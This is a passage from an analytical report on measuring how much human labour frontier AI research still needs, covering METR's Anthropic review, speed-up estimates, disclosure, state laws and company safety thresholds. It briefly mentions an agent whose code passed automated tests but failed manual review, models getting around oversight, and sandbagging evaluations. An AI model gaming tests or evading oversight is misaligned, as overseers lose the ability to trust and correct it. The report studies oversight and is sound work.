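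Relying on AI may erode that understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026) on developers learning a new programming library. Using AI impaired their grasp of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. Reviewers need these skills. Because the experiments studied people learning something new, they don't show how quickly experienced engineers would lose skills they acquired years earlier. But they suggest that new staff who start out with agents may never become as good at reviewing as the people they replace.

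A company could let software approve routine commands so that people have time to study fewer contributions in more depth. To decide which work to hand over, it could plant known flaws in training code and experiment reports, then compare how many flaws the staff find, how many an AI reviewer finds, and how many they find together. It would have to repeat the comparison at the end of a long shift and with each new model, because both kinds of reviewer can get worse while the number of approvals stays the same.

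## Checking the indicators against the real pace of research

Every count so far measures the work that goes into a generation of AI. Finding out whether less human work has also meant faster progress requires a separate measure of pace and a way to rule out other causes. The evidence ranges from trials with individual programmers to an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic.

### What programmers believe and what a clock records

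In 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly choosing for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies. But the trial is still a reason to be wary of self-reports, because skilled people were wrong even about whether AI had sped them up or slowed them down.

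METR (2025) also ran an agent on a small set of the same tasks. The agent's code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed manual review. A company that scored agents by tests alone would have credited this one with work that a person still had to finish.

METR (2026) has since collected new data on how AI affects developers' speed. Developers from the first trial now needed about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error was wide enough to include no effect. Many developers kept some tasks out of the follow-up because they didn't want to do them without AI. These were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so the measured gain is probably smaller than the real one. As people come to rely on AI, it gets harder to find anyone who will work without it for comparison.

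Surveys can estimate how much AI increases researchers' output without requiring anyone to give it up. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so in principle it excluded extra code that nobody would have written without AI. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have considered the question carefully and developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

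### From faster people to faster progress

"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* separates three kinds of speed-up:

| Speed-up | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Serial labor acceleration | How many times faster would everyone have to work, without AI, to be as productive as they are now? |
| Parallel labor acceleration | How many times more people would the company need without AI? |
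| Current work acceleration | How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI? |

A serial speed-up of four is much more valuable than a parallel speed-up of four, because four people can't do four steps at once if each step depends on the one before. In OpenAI's headcount survey, the median respondent would trade 40% of the team for agents, which implies a parallel speed-up of about 1.7.

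Even a true serial speed-up of four wouldn't make models improve four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Redwood Research's post uses this rough formula:

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is how many times faster people work, and C is how many times more compute they have for experiments. If L is 4 and C stays at 1, research goes about 2.15 times faster. But research produces only about two-thirds of AI progress, by the post's estimate, and larger training runs produce the rest. So overall progress goes about 1.75 times faster (two-thirds of 2.15, plus one-third). To double the overall pace, people would have to work about 5.3 times faster.

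The exponents are guesses. The post describes values between 0.3 and 0.7 for labor as somewhat plausible, and across that range a fourfold labor speed-up makes progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. Anthropic had estimated that doubling overall progress would take about a fortyfold productivity gain, roughly ten times what it observed. But under Redwood Research's formula, a fortyfold labor speed-up would make overall progress more than five times as fast.

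The post's author didn't believe the fourfold figure. Their low-confidence guess was a serial speed-up of about 1.55, which the formula converts into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa (2026) reached a higher estimate from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's merged code. In every economic model he tried, the serial speed-up from coding agents was above two, provided that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure overstates productivity, which casts doubt on that assumption.

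### Tests that take people out of the middle

Small experiments can show directly what agents achieve with less human involvement. In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, agents closed 97% of the performance gap and two researchers closed 23%, but the agents worked far more hours. If the researchers worked 40 hours each, they closed about 0.29 percentage points of the gap per hour, while the agents closed 0.12. The last points were probably harder to gain than the first, and an agent hour cost only about $22, so the researchers weren't necessarily better at the task. The agents' advantage was that they could work in parallel, share findings and keep working at low cost.

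This helps only on problems where agents can tell whether they are making progress, and here people supplied the scoring rules. The winning method also transferred poorly to full-size models, so a large gain on a small problem may contribute little to the next generation of AI.

Anthropic runs another small test with every model it releases, in which Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model without breaking the code. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a gain in real training speed, because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

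The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, offers a check on such results. Anyone can try to beat the record time for training a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy. According to 4o4-ai's summary of an analysis of the contest's history, 36 contributors set 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026 and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. As of April 2026, the official history credited only four records to AI agents. Contributors may have used AI without disclosing it, but the contest is still an example of very fast progress with people behind most of the advances.

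Many people expected choosing what to try next to stay human longer than any other part of research. Anthropic looked for moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model judge whether the next step they suggested was better than the researcher's. In 129 such cases, the best model beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. The models had become useful for catching mistakes but couldn't yet match researchers' good decisions.

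In a later test, *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. If this result carried over to a frontier AI company, it would weaken the case that choosing experiments is the last human bottleneck. But people set the eight tasks, and a company also has to decide which questions deserve its compute.

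### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Only evidence from inside a company can show whether all this has changed the pace of its research. METR investigated Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with a team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited the team to review its internal data and interview its staff. The team wanted to know whether the company's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of that was due to AI.

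Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about 15 interviews and internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data also covered unreleased models, though Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to them or to Anthropic's systems.

METR's public estimate relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

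| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The overall judgment covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how it relates to broader real-world ability. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes further gains harder to see.

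METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, and AI would multiply that by about 1.7. METR calls the guess substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check it because of Anthropic's redactions.

Anthropic had been more cautious in its own August 2026 risk report. It said AI was making its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, and that it had become less confident in this assessment because its task-based tests were saturating (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The two reports therefore differ less than their headlines suggest. They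 also make slightly different comparisons, since "twice as fast as without AI" and "twice as fast as last year" are the same only if nothing except AI changed.

The AI Futures Project's November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast is only as strong as that estimate and doesn't provide an independent check.

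A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI is helping researchers far more than twofold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's finding. Training compute hasn't grown any faster, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so her very uncertain estimate is about tenfold. This is close to the roughly twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff now report informally.

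That agreement is less reassuring because staff have probably overestimated before. Redwood Research earlier guessed, based on Mythos Preview, that the speed-up was only 1.55. Either AI's contribution grew more than sixfold within months, that guess was much too low, or something other than AI explains more of the doubling than METR thinks.

### What else could have doubled the pace

More compute is the obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it, but companies also use compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that once AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for experiments. He calculates that accounting for this extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below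 50%.

Redwood Research's formula gives a rough idea of why. If labor and experiment compute both rise by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the resulting gain in research speed, measured on a log scale. If METR's 80% covers both the AI labor and the compute added to match it, AI labor alone accounts for about 44%. One could reply that the extra compute was only worth buying because of AI, so the gain from it should also count as due to AI. The dispute is partly about how to define "due to AI", but Anthropic could publish how much compute it gave its researchers.

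Hiring is a weaker explanation for a faster pace of research. Cotra assumes that the human workforce has kept growing at about its old rate. If so, hiring can explain continued progress but not faster progress.

New methods are an explanation for the acceleration that is harder to dismiss. A recent post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, points out that OpenAI's models had a similar acceleration in 2024. Their scores began to rise about twice as fast around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which reinforcement learning trains to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same improvement a year later, and agents get the credit because they happened to be good by then.

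METR accepts that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration, but thinks AI explains most of the speed today. The public data can't settle this. As nostalgebraist observes, OpenAI's trend stayed steep after 2024, when agents were too weak to be the cause. Continued speed therefore doesn't by itself point to AI, even though one might expect the effect of a new training method to fade.

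A single large model can also make a trend look steeper than it is. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that it fits a jump in capability with the Mythos models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the released models alone could be explained by a jump with no acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule this out. This matters for outside observers, who usually see only what a company releases.

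Frequent releases can be misleading in a similar way, because a company that publishes a model every month seems to improve more steadily than one that releases the same gains once a year. To deal with this, Epoch AI estimates the best available capability for every day, including days between releases, and compares those values.

Combining data from several companies can also mislead, because the total can speed up even if no single company does. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) shows this with revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. An industry-wide index of capabilities can accelerate in the same way when a faster company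 takes the lead.

### OpenAI's pre-training loss

Pre-training loss can track the pace of research without relying on benchmarks. It measures how badly a base model predicts text it hasn't seen, and is often expressed as perplexity. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) and proposed that developers use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards.

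In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) compared 13 models since GPT-3.5 on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

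Loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that capabilities improved seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, mostly through post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's own loss curve in response, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning entirely.

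Two broader capability indices don't show the break from trend seen in OpenAI's loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December that this difference could arise because models vary in how well they use additional output tokens. Part of the break might also come from how the loss is measured. OpenAI has changed how its models divide text into tokens and acknowledges that its test sample is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that either created the pattern.

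Even if the break is real, agents may not have caused it. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) proposes that OpenAI struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of mostly human research all at once and used the larger stock of compute it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model released around the time of the break as the result of two years of research.

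The usage records fit this explanation. In late March, after the break, the median OpenAI researcher was using $14 of agent time a day, and agents completed only 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. People must therefore have done most of the research behind the first models on the steeper trend. Agents could have contributed much more to later models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI staff credited partly to Codex. The steeper trend may therefore have started because of human work and continued partly because of automation.

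### Does compute limit the gain?

If experiments need more compute than a company has, further reductions in human work will save wages without speeding up progress much. The strength of this limit depends on how well labor can replace compute. In the table below, labor and compute have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and the constant-elasticity formula gives the resulting research speed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Unlimited labor |
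|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | no limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between research labor and compute is 0.5, a company that automated all its research would go at most twice as fast until it got more chips. A hundredfold increase in labor would speed up research far more if the elasticity were 2.

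Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four AI companies. When they treated all experiments alike, labor and compute were good substitutes, with an elasticity well above 1. When they assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models, the elasticity was close to zero. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The agents' results in April are one example where they couldn't, because those results transferred poorly to full-size models.

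Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), doubt that automating researchers would speed up progress much by itself, because research also needs compute for experiments. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more open to the possibility. Their paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that past gains in software efficiency may have been large enough for AI-driven research to keep accelerating even on a fixed stock of chips.

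TasteVal suggests that one way around a shortage of experiment compute is to get more out of each unit. By Redwood Research's formula, getting 2.3 times as much would make research about 45% faster, even if people and agents worked no faster.

Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling driven by labor rules out the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because compute hasn't grown any faster. He still thinks a bottleneck could appear later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without bigger training runs.

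His argument depends on the exact numbers. If AI made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, Redwood Research's weighting implies that the pace of research itself roughly doubled. At an elasticity of 0.5, the table shows that doubling only with unlimited labor, so METR's central estimate does count against a limit that strict. But if Tadepalli is right that compute for experiments also grew faster, research could have doubled in pace even under a strict limit. Davidson's and Tadepalli's claims about compute can both be true only if growth in experiment compute sped up while growth in total compute did not.

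### Which indicators have moved with pace

Researchers can now compare several measures of the human share with a measure of pace at the same company. Anthropic's capability index has risen faster since October 2025, and OpenAI's loss has fallen faster since February 2026.

| Indicator | What happened to it | Comparison with pace |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code per engineer, Anthropic | Began rising in 2025, reached 8 times its 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Same direction, much larger change |
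| Share of AI R&D led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Rose after the pace had already increased |
| Agent-workdays per human workday, OpenAI | Below 1 before June 2026, 3.1 by mid-August | Rose after the pace had already increased |
| Agents' unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks, OpenAI | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | Rose while loss was falling quickly |
| Removal loss in AI research | Probably still close to 100% over a long absence | Little or no change while the pace roughly doubled |

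Merged code was the earliest sign of the acceleration at Anthropic, but it rose eightfold while the pace of research only doubled. The AI-led share was still under 1% four months after Anthropic's trend changed, so it can't explain why the acceleration began, though it may help explain why the pace has stayed high. OpenAI's ratio of agent time to human time also lagged.

Removal loss hardly moved. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". The pace of progress at Anthropic apparently doubled while people remained essential, so a government that waited for removal loss to fall would have missed the acceleration. METR had anticipated this kind of acceleration in its May review, which criticized Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the chance that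 progress would speed up substantially before full automation.

Headcount also hasn't fallen as the pace has risen, if Cotra is right that the workforce has kept growing at about its old rate. Neither company has published figures over time for human hours per project, the most informative of the missing measures.

Two companies with one change of trend each are too few to establish causation. A company could learn more by giving its newest internal model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others, while holding every team's compute fixed. It would then count how many of each team's ideas survive testing and enter a core training run. Because few ideas get that far, the company would have to repeat the experiment over several models. The teams that had to wait might also object, as METR's developers did.

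## Who can obtain and verify the figures

The company that makes a generation of AI holds the records that would best show how much human labor that generation needs. Outsiders can estimate a few figures from public sources, and evaluators and governments can see more if the company or the law allows it. The table lists the widest audience that could reasonably see each kind of indicator.

| Who can see it | Indicators |
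|---|---|
| Anyone | Rough headcounts from online profiles, chip shipments, estimates of compute based on spending, scores of released models |
| Evaluators with access | Scores of unreleased models, staff surveys, time records, human hours per project |
| Governments, in confidence | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts research, division of compute, capital share |
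| The company alone | Individual pay and screen records, complete agent logs, unpublished training methods |

The row for governments follows the recommendations of Chan and colleagues, who also rate the sensitivity of each of their 14 metrics. They rate only two as highly sensitive without qualification: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, which would reveal a company's strategy, and the division of compute, which would show rivals the company's resources and how productively it uses them. They rate capital share as moderately sensitive, and staff surveys and scores on research tasks as having low sensitivity.

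Data on how researchers spend their time rates only low to moderate in commercial sensitivity, although detailed breakdowns could reveal a company's priorities. Commercial secrecy is therefore a weak reason to withhold a figure such as the median share of time that researchers spend reviewing AI's work. Human hours per project are more sensitive, because a rival who knew the company's headcount could estimate how many projects it runs.

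Chan and colleagues also want companies to compare how fast AI is automating safety research with how fast it is automating capabilities research. Outsiders can hardly observe this, but third parties could estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and write surveys and time-tracking software for companies to use. If several companies used the same survey, their answers would be easier to compare.

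### What an industry-wide total hides

Chan and colleagues recommend confidential reporting to governments, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Aggregates protect individual companies but can hide the company that matters most. Suppose three companies of equal size use 30%, 6% and 6% of their compute for internal agents. The average is 14%, which is not close to any company's share. If the first company's share jumps to 45%, the average rises by only five points, to 19%.

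Totals also protect secrets poorly when few companies report. If only two do, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A government could collect each company's figure and publish the average and the highest figure, without naming the company it came from. Readers might guess which company it was, but they could at least tell if one company had moved far ahead.

### What Anthropic showed METR

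METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic is the most detailed public example of what a reviewer with access can learn. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, including measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, compute for each kind of training, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. According to Brinsa, METR also learned when models became available to most employees. Anyone counting labor needs those dates because employees can have access to a model well before its public release.

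Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani note that the company supplied the internal data. An evaluator who receives a spreadsheet of working hours can check the arithmetic, but needs the underlying records to find out whether it omits a team.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, while Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them. At the top of its report, METR says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. A table in the report lists the kinds of evidence METR couldn't describe publicly. Bot Mutiny summarizes these as key intermediate measures, estimates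 of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's concern is serious because publishing a way to speed up research could intensify the race that worries METR. But it applies much more strongly to publishing a new training method than to publishing the number of hours people spend checking results.

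The redactions matter more because the evidence was ambiguous. METR says that much of what it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read the same data differently, and Brinsa reports that METR's own team disagreed about the pace of progress. Giving the unredacted evidence to a second evaluator would test METR's judgment without showing the evidence to competitors.

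Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report exposed an important difference from the public one. The public version said that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of the company's research, but the private version, as Brinsa quotes it, added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version couldn't tell how close Anthropic's own estimate was to a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

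Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the review, Anthropic dropped a plan to have METR examine how it divided compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic had proposed tracking compute allocation, so outside confirmation would have been especially useful.

METR took no payment for the review, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it mostly used to analyze data. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access to companies, so even an unpaid evaluator can have a reason to hold back criticism.

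Mowshowitz endorses the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Lawmakers could then see the full report without the company's permission, although they would need experts to interpret it and a way to keep it from competitors.

### What the companies have offered

Anthropic has begun to carry out its plan to embed outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The company is also working with the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators need technical expertise and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

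The six-member METR team has Anthropic equipment and desks. According to the headline of 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of the team's risk analysis. But *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. METR can therefore publish a warning, but may not be able to publish all the evidence behind it.

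Access of this kind would make a labor count easier to check if evaluators could pick their own sample of projects and trace each one through the company's systems. They would still need an agreed definition to check against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't make standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. She argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. Measurement of the human share isn't standardized either. Even if an auditor confirmed that Anthropic had followed its own method for calculating that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D, readers wouldn't know whether another company's 26% meant the same thing.

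OpenAI says companies should be required to publicly track progress toward recursive self-improvement. A requirement would apply to its competitors too, so no company would lose out by being the only one to disclose. Voluntary disclosure can also spread, as it did when Kaplan published Anthropic's pre-training loss curve in response to OpenAI's. But neither curve contains information about human labor, so a requirement to "track progress" would have to name the labor measures it covers.

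### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI companies, and the European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI. All four sets of rules address AI R&D or the internal use of models, but none requires a company to report human hours, headcount per project or the share of research tasks that people do.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Chan and colleagues point out that this includes the risk that a model gets around oversight. A company can meet this requirement by describing its procedures, without reporting how much of the work its staff do.

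New York's RAISE Act uses much the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois law closely follows the definitions and structure of both earlier laws. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, all three require a published safety framework, transparency reports and reports of critical safety incidents. These documents could mention automation but don't have to quantify it.

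Illinois' Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, goes further on verification. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must regularly send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

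The summaries concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines partly by deaths and serious injuries. A company whose AI agents had taken over most of its research could conclude that the risk was low and submit a summary without mentioning the change.

Illinois is also the first US state to require an annual independent audit of a company's compliance with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor would probably examine a labor figure only if the company had made it part of its safety framework. Many frameworks address AI R&D automation, but mainly in terms of what models can do or how much they speed up research. The law takes effect in January 2027, but Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that many of the law's main duties begin only in 2028.

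The EU code, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to calling for information about R&D automation. Signatories are expected to describe how a model has been used to develop, oversee or evaluate models, and the code lists the ability to automate AI R&D among the capabilities that may create systemic risk. But a company could answer "our engineers use it to write and test code" whether AI does a tenth of the work or nearly all of it.

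### How a company could change the number

A company has reasons to misreport automation in either direction, and it might not have to falsify any records to do so. Chan and colleagues warn that it might understate automation for fear of government intervention. It might also overstate automation to impress investors or to sell its agents.

Consider an invented company with 1,000 researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year. They complete 50 projects, so each project takes 40,000 human hours. Any of these changes would lower that figure even if everyone kept doing the same work:

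| Change | Reported hours per project | Cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| The company reclassifies 200 researchers as product staff | 32,000 | Interviews with a random sample of staff, including product staff |
| A supplier employs 200 of the researchers instead | 32,000 | Supplier invoices and contractors' access to research systems |
| The company divides each project into two | 20,000 | Compute per project, and ideas that reach a core training run |
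| The company stops counting meetings and review, which take 30% of the time | 28,000 | Last year's figure, recalculated with the new definition |

If the company made all four changes, and the first two affected different people, it would report 8,400 hours per project, a 79% fall without any automation.

Each change could also have an honest reason. Researchers do move to product teams, and a company may hire a supplier because it can't recruit enough specialists. The best protection is to publish a list of such changes with the figures, and to report the figures under both the old and the new definition for at least a year. Readers could then see how much of a fall came from the new definition.

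Access records provide a simple test for both reclassification and outsourcing. If a company reports 800 researchers but 1,000 people regularly change its research code or start experiments, the evaluator should ask who the other 200 are. Some may be security engineers or managers, so the difference doesn't prove manipulation. The test would miss people who share an account.

Dividing a supplier's invoice by its hourly rate gives the approximate hours worked. If the company pays a supplier $40 million for research staff at $100 an hour, it has bought 400,000 hours, about what 200 full-time researchers work in a year. Capital share can also help reveal outsourced labor, because its denominator includes payments to suppliers as well as wages. If the supplier charges what the company used to pay its own staff, reported human hours fall but capital share stays the same. This check fails if a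 cloud provider bills for chips and engineers together and the company records the whole amount as compute.

Ratings of how much AI leads the work depend on judgment, so they are easier to manipulate than counts of human hours. An evaluator could mix last year's sessions with recent ones, remove the dates and ask independent raters to score them all by the same rules. If last year's sessions score much higher than they did originally, at least part of the reported rise comes from differences in scoring rather than changes in the agents.

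A company that wanted to look less automated could require staff to approve more of its agents' work without giving them time to read it. Recorded human hours and approvals would rise. Measuring the time spent per change would reveal some of this, and comprehension audits would show whether staff understood what they had approved.

Governments could check headcounts against payroll tax records, which show how many people a company pays but not what they do. Employees know what the work involves, and may be the first to notice when a colleague gets a new job title but keeps doing the same work. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections that the Illinois law creates for employees who raise AI safety concerns. An employee who reported a misleading count of research hours might first have to show that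 it was a safety concern.

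## Whether a falling human share should trigger action

Frontier AI companies have promised to act when AI capabilities or the pace of research reach certain measured levels, but none of these triggers measures human work. A trigger based on the human share would be worth adding if it caught dangers that the existing triggers miss or catch later.

### What the existing triggers test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the first, High, when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI must then apply stricter security controls.

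A model reaches the second level, Critical, when it can fully automate AI R&D. Either of two signs is enough: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new generation of models developed in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

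The speed test would give a late warning. If OpenAI waited three months to be sure the pace was sustained, it would build about three more generations in the meantime. The agent test could give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and that the framework doesn't say what more a "superhuman research-scientist" would have to do. The essay also objects that OpenAI certifies its own result. Outside organizations tested the earlier model GPT-5.5 for biological risks, cybersecurity and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), but none tested it for self-improvement.

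This wording dates from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also bases its AI R&D threshold on speed. AI meets the threshold if it compresses two years of progress into one, which is why the company's August risk report discussed a factor of two. Version 3 relies mainly on such reports to explain how Anthropic keeps the risk low, whereas earlier versions required the company to hold back a model until its safeguards were ready.

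The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for speed and one for capability. A model reaches the speed level when its use has sped up AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It reaches the capability level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

| Trigger | What it tests | What must follow |
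|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Capability, judged by its effect on researchers | Stricter security |
| OpenAI, Critical | Capability (a superhuman research agent) or speed (5 times the 2024 pace) | A halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic | Speed (2 times) | An account of the risk and the safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Speed (about 2 times) | A safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
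| Google DeepMind, automation | Capability (replacing a whole team) | The same review |

Google DeepMind's automation level comes closest to testing human involvement, but a model could reach it while every researcher stayed at work. The speed thresholds also differ a great deal, so the same research speed could trigger action at one company and not at another. METR's central estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of the pace with AI responsible for most of the increase, is close to the twofold thresholds and far below OpenAI's fivefold one.

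### How OpenAI applied its Critical level

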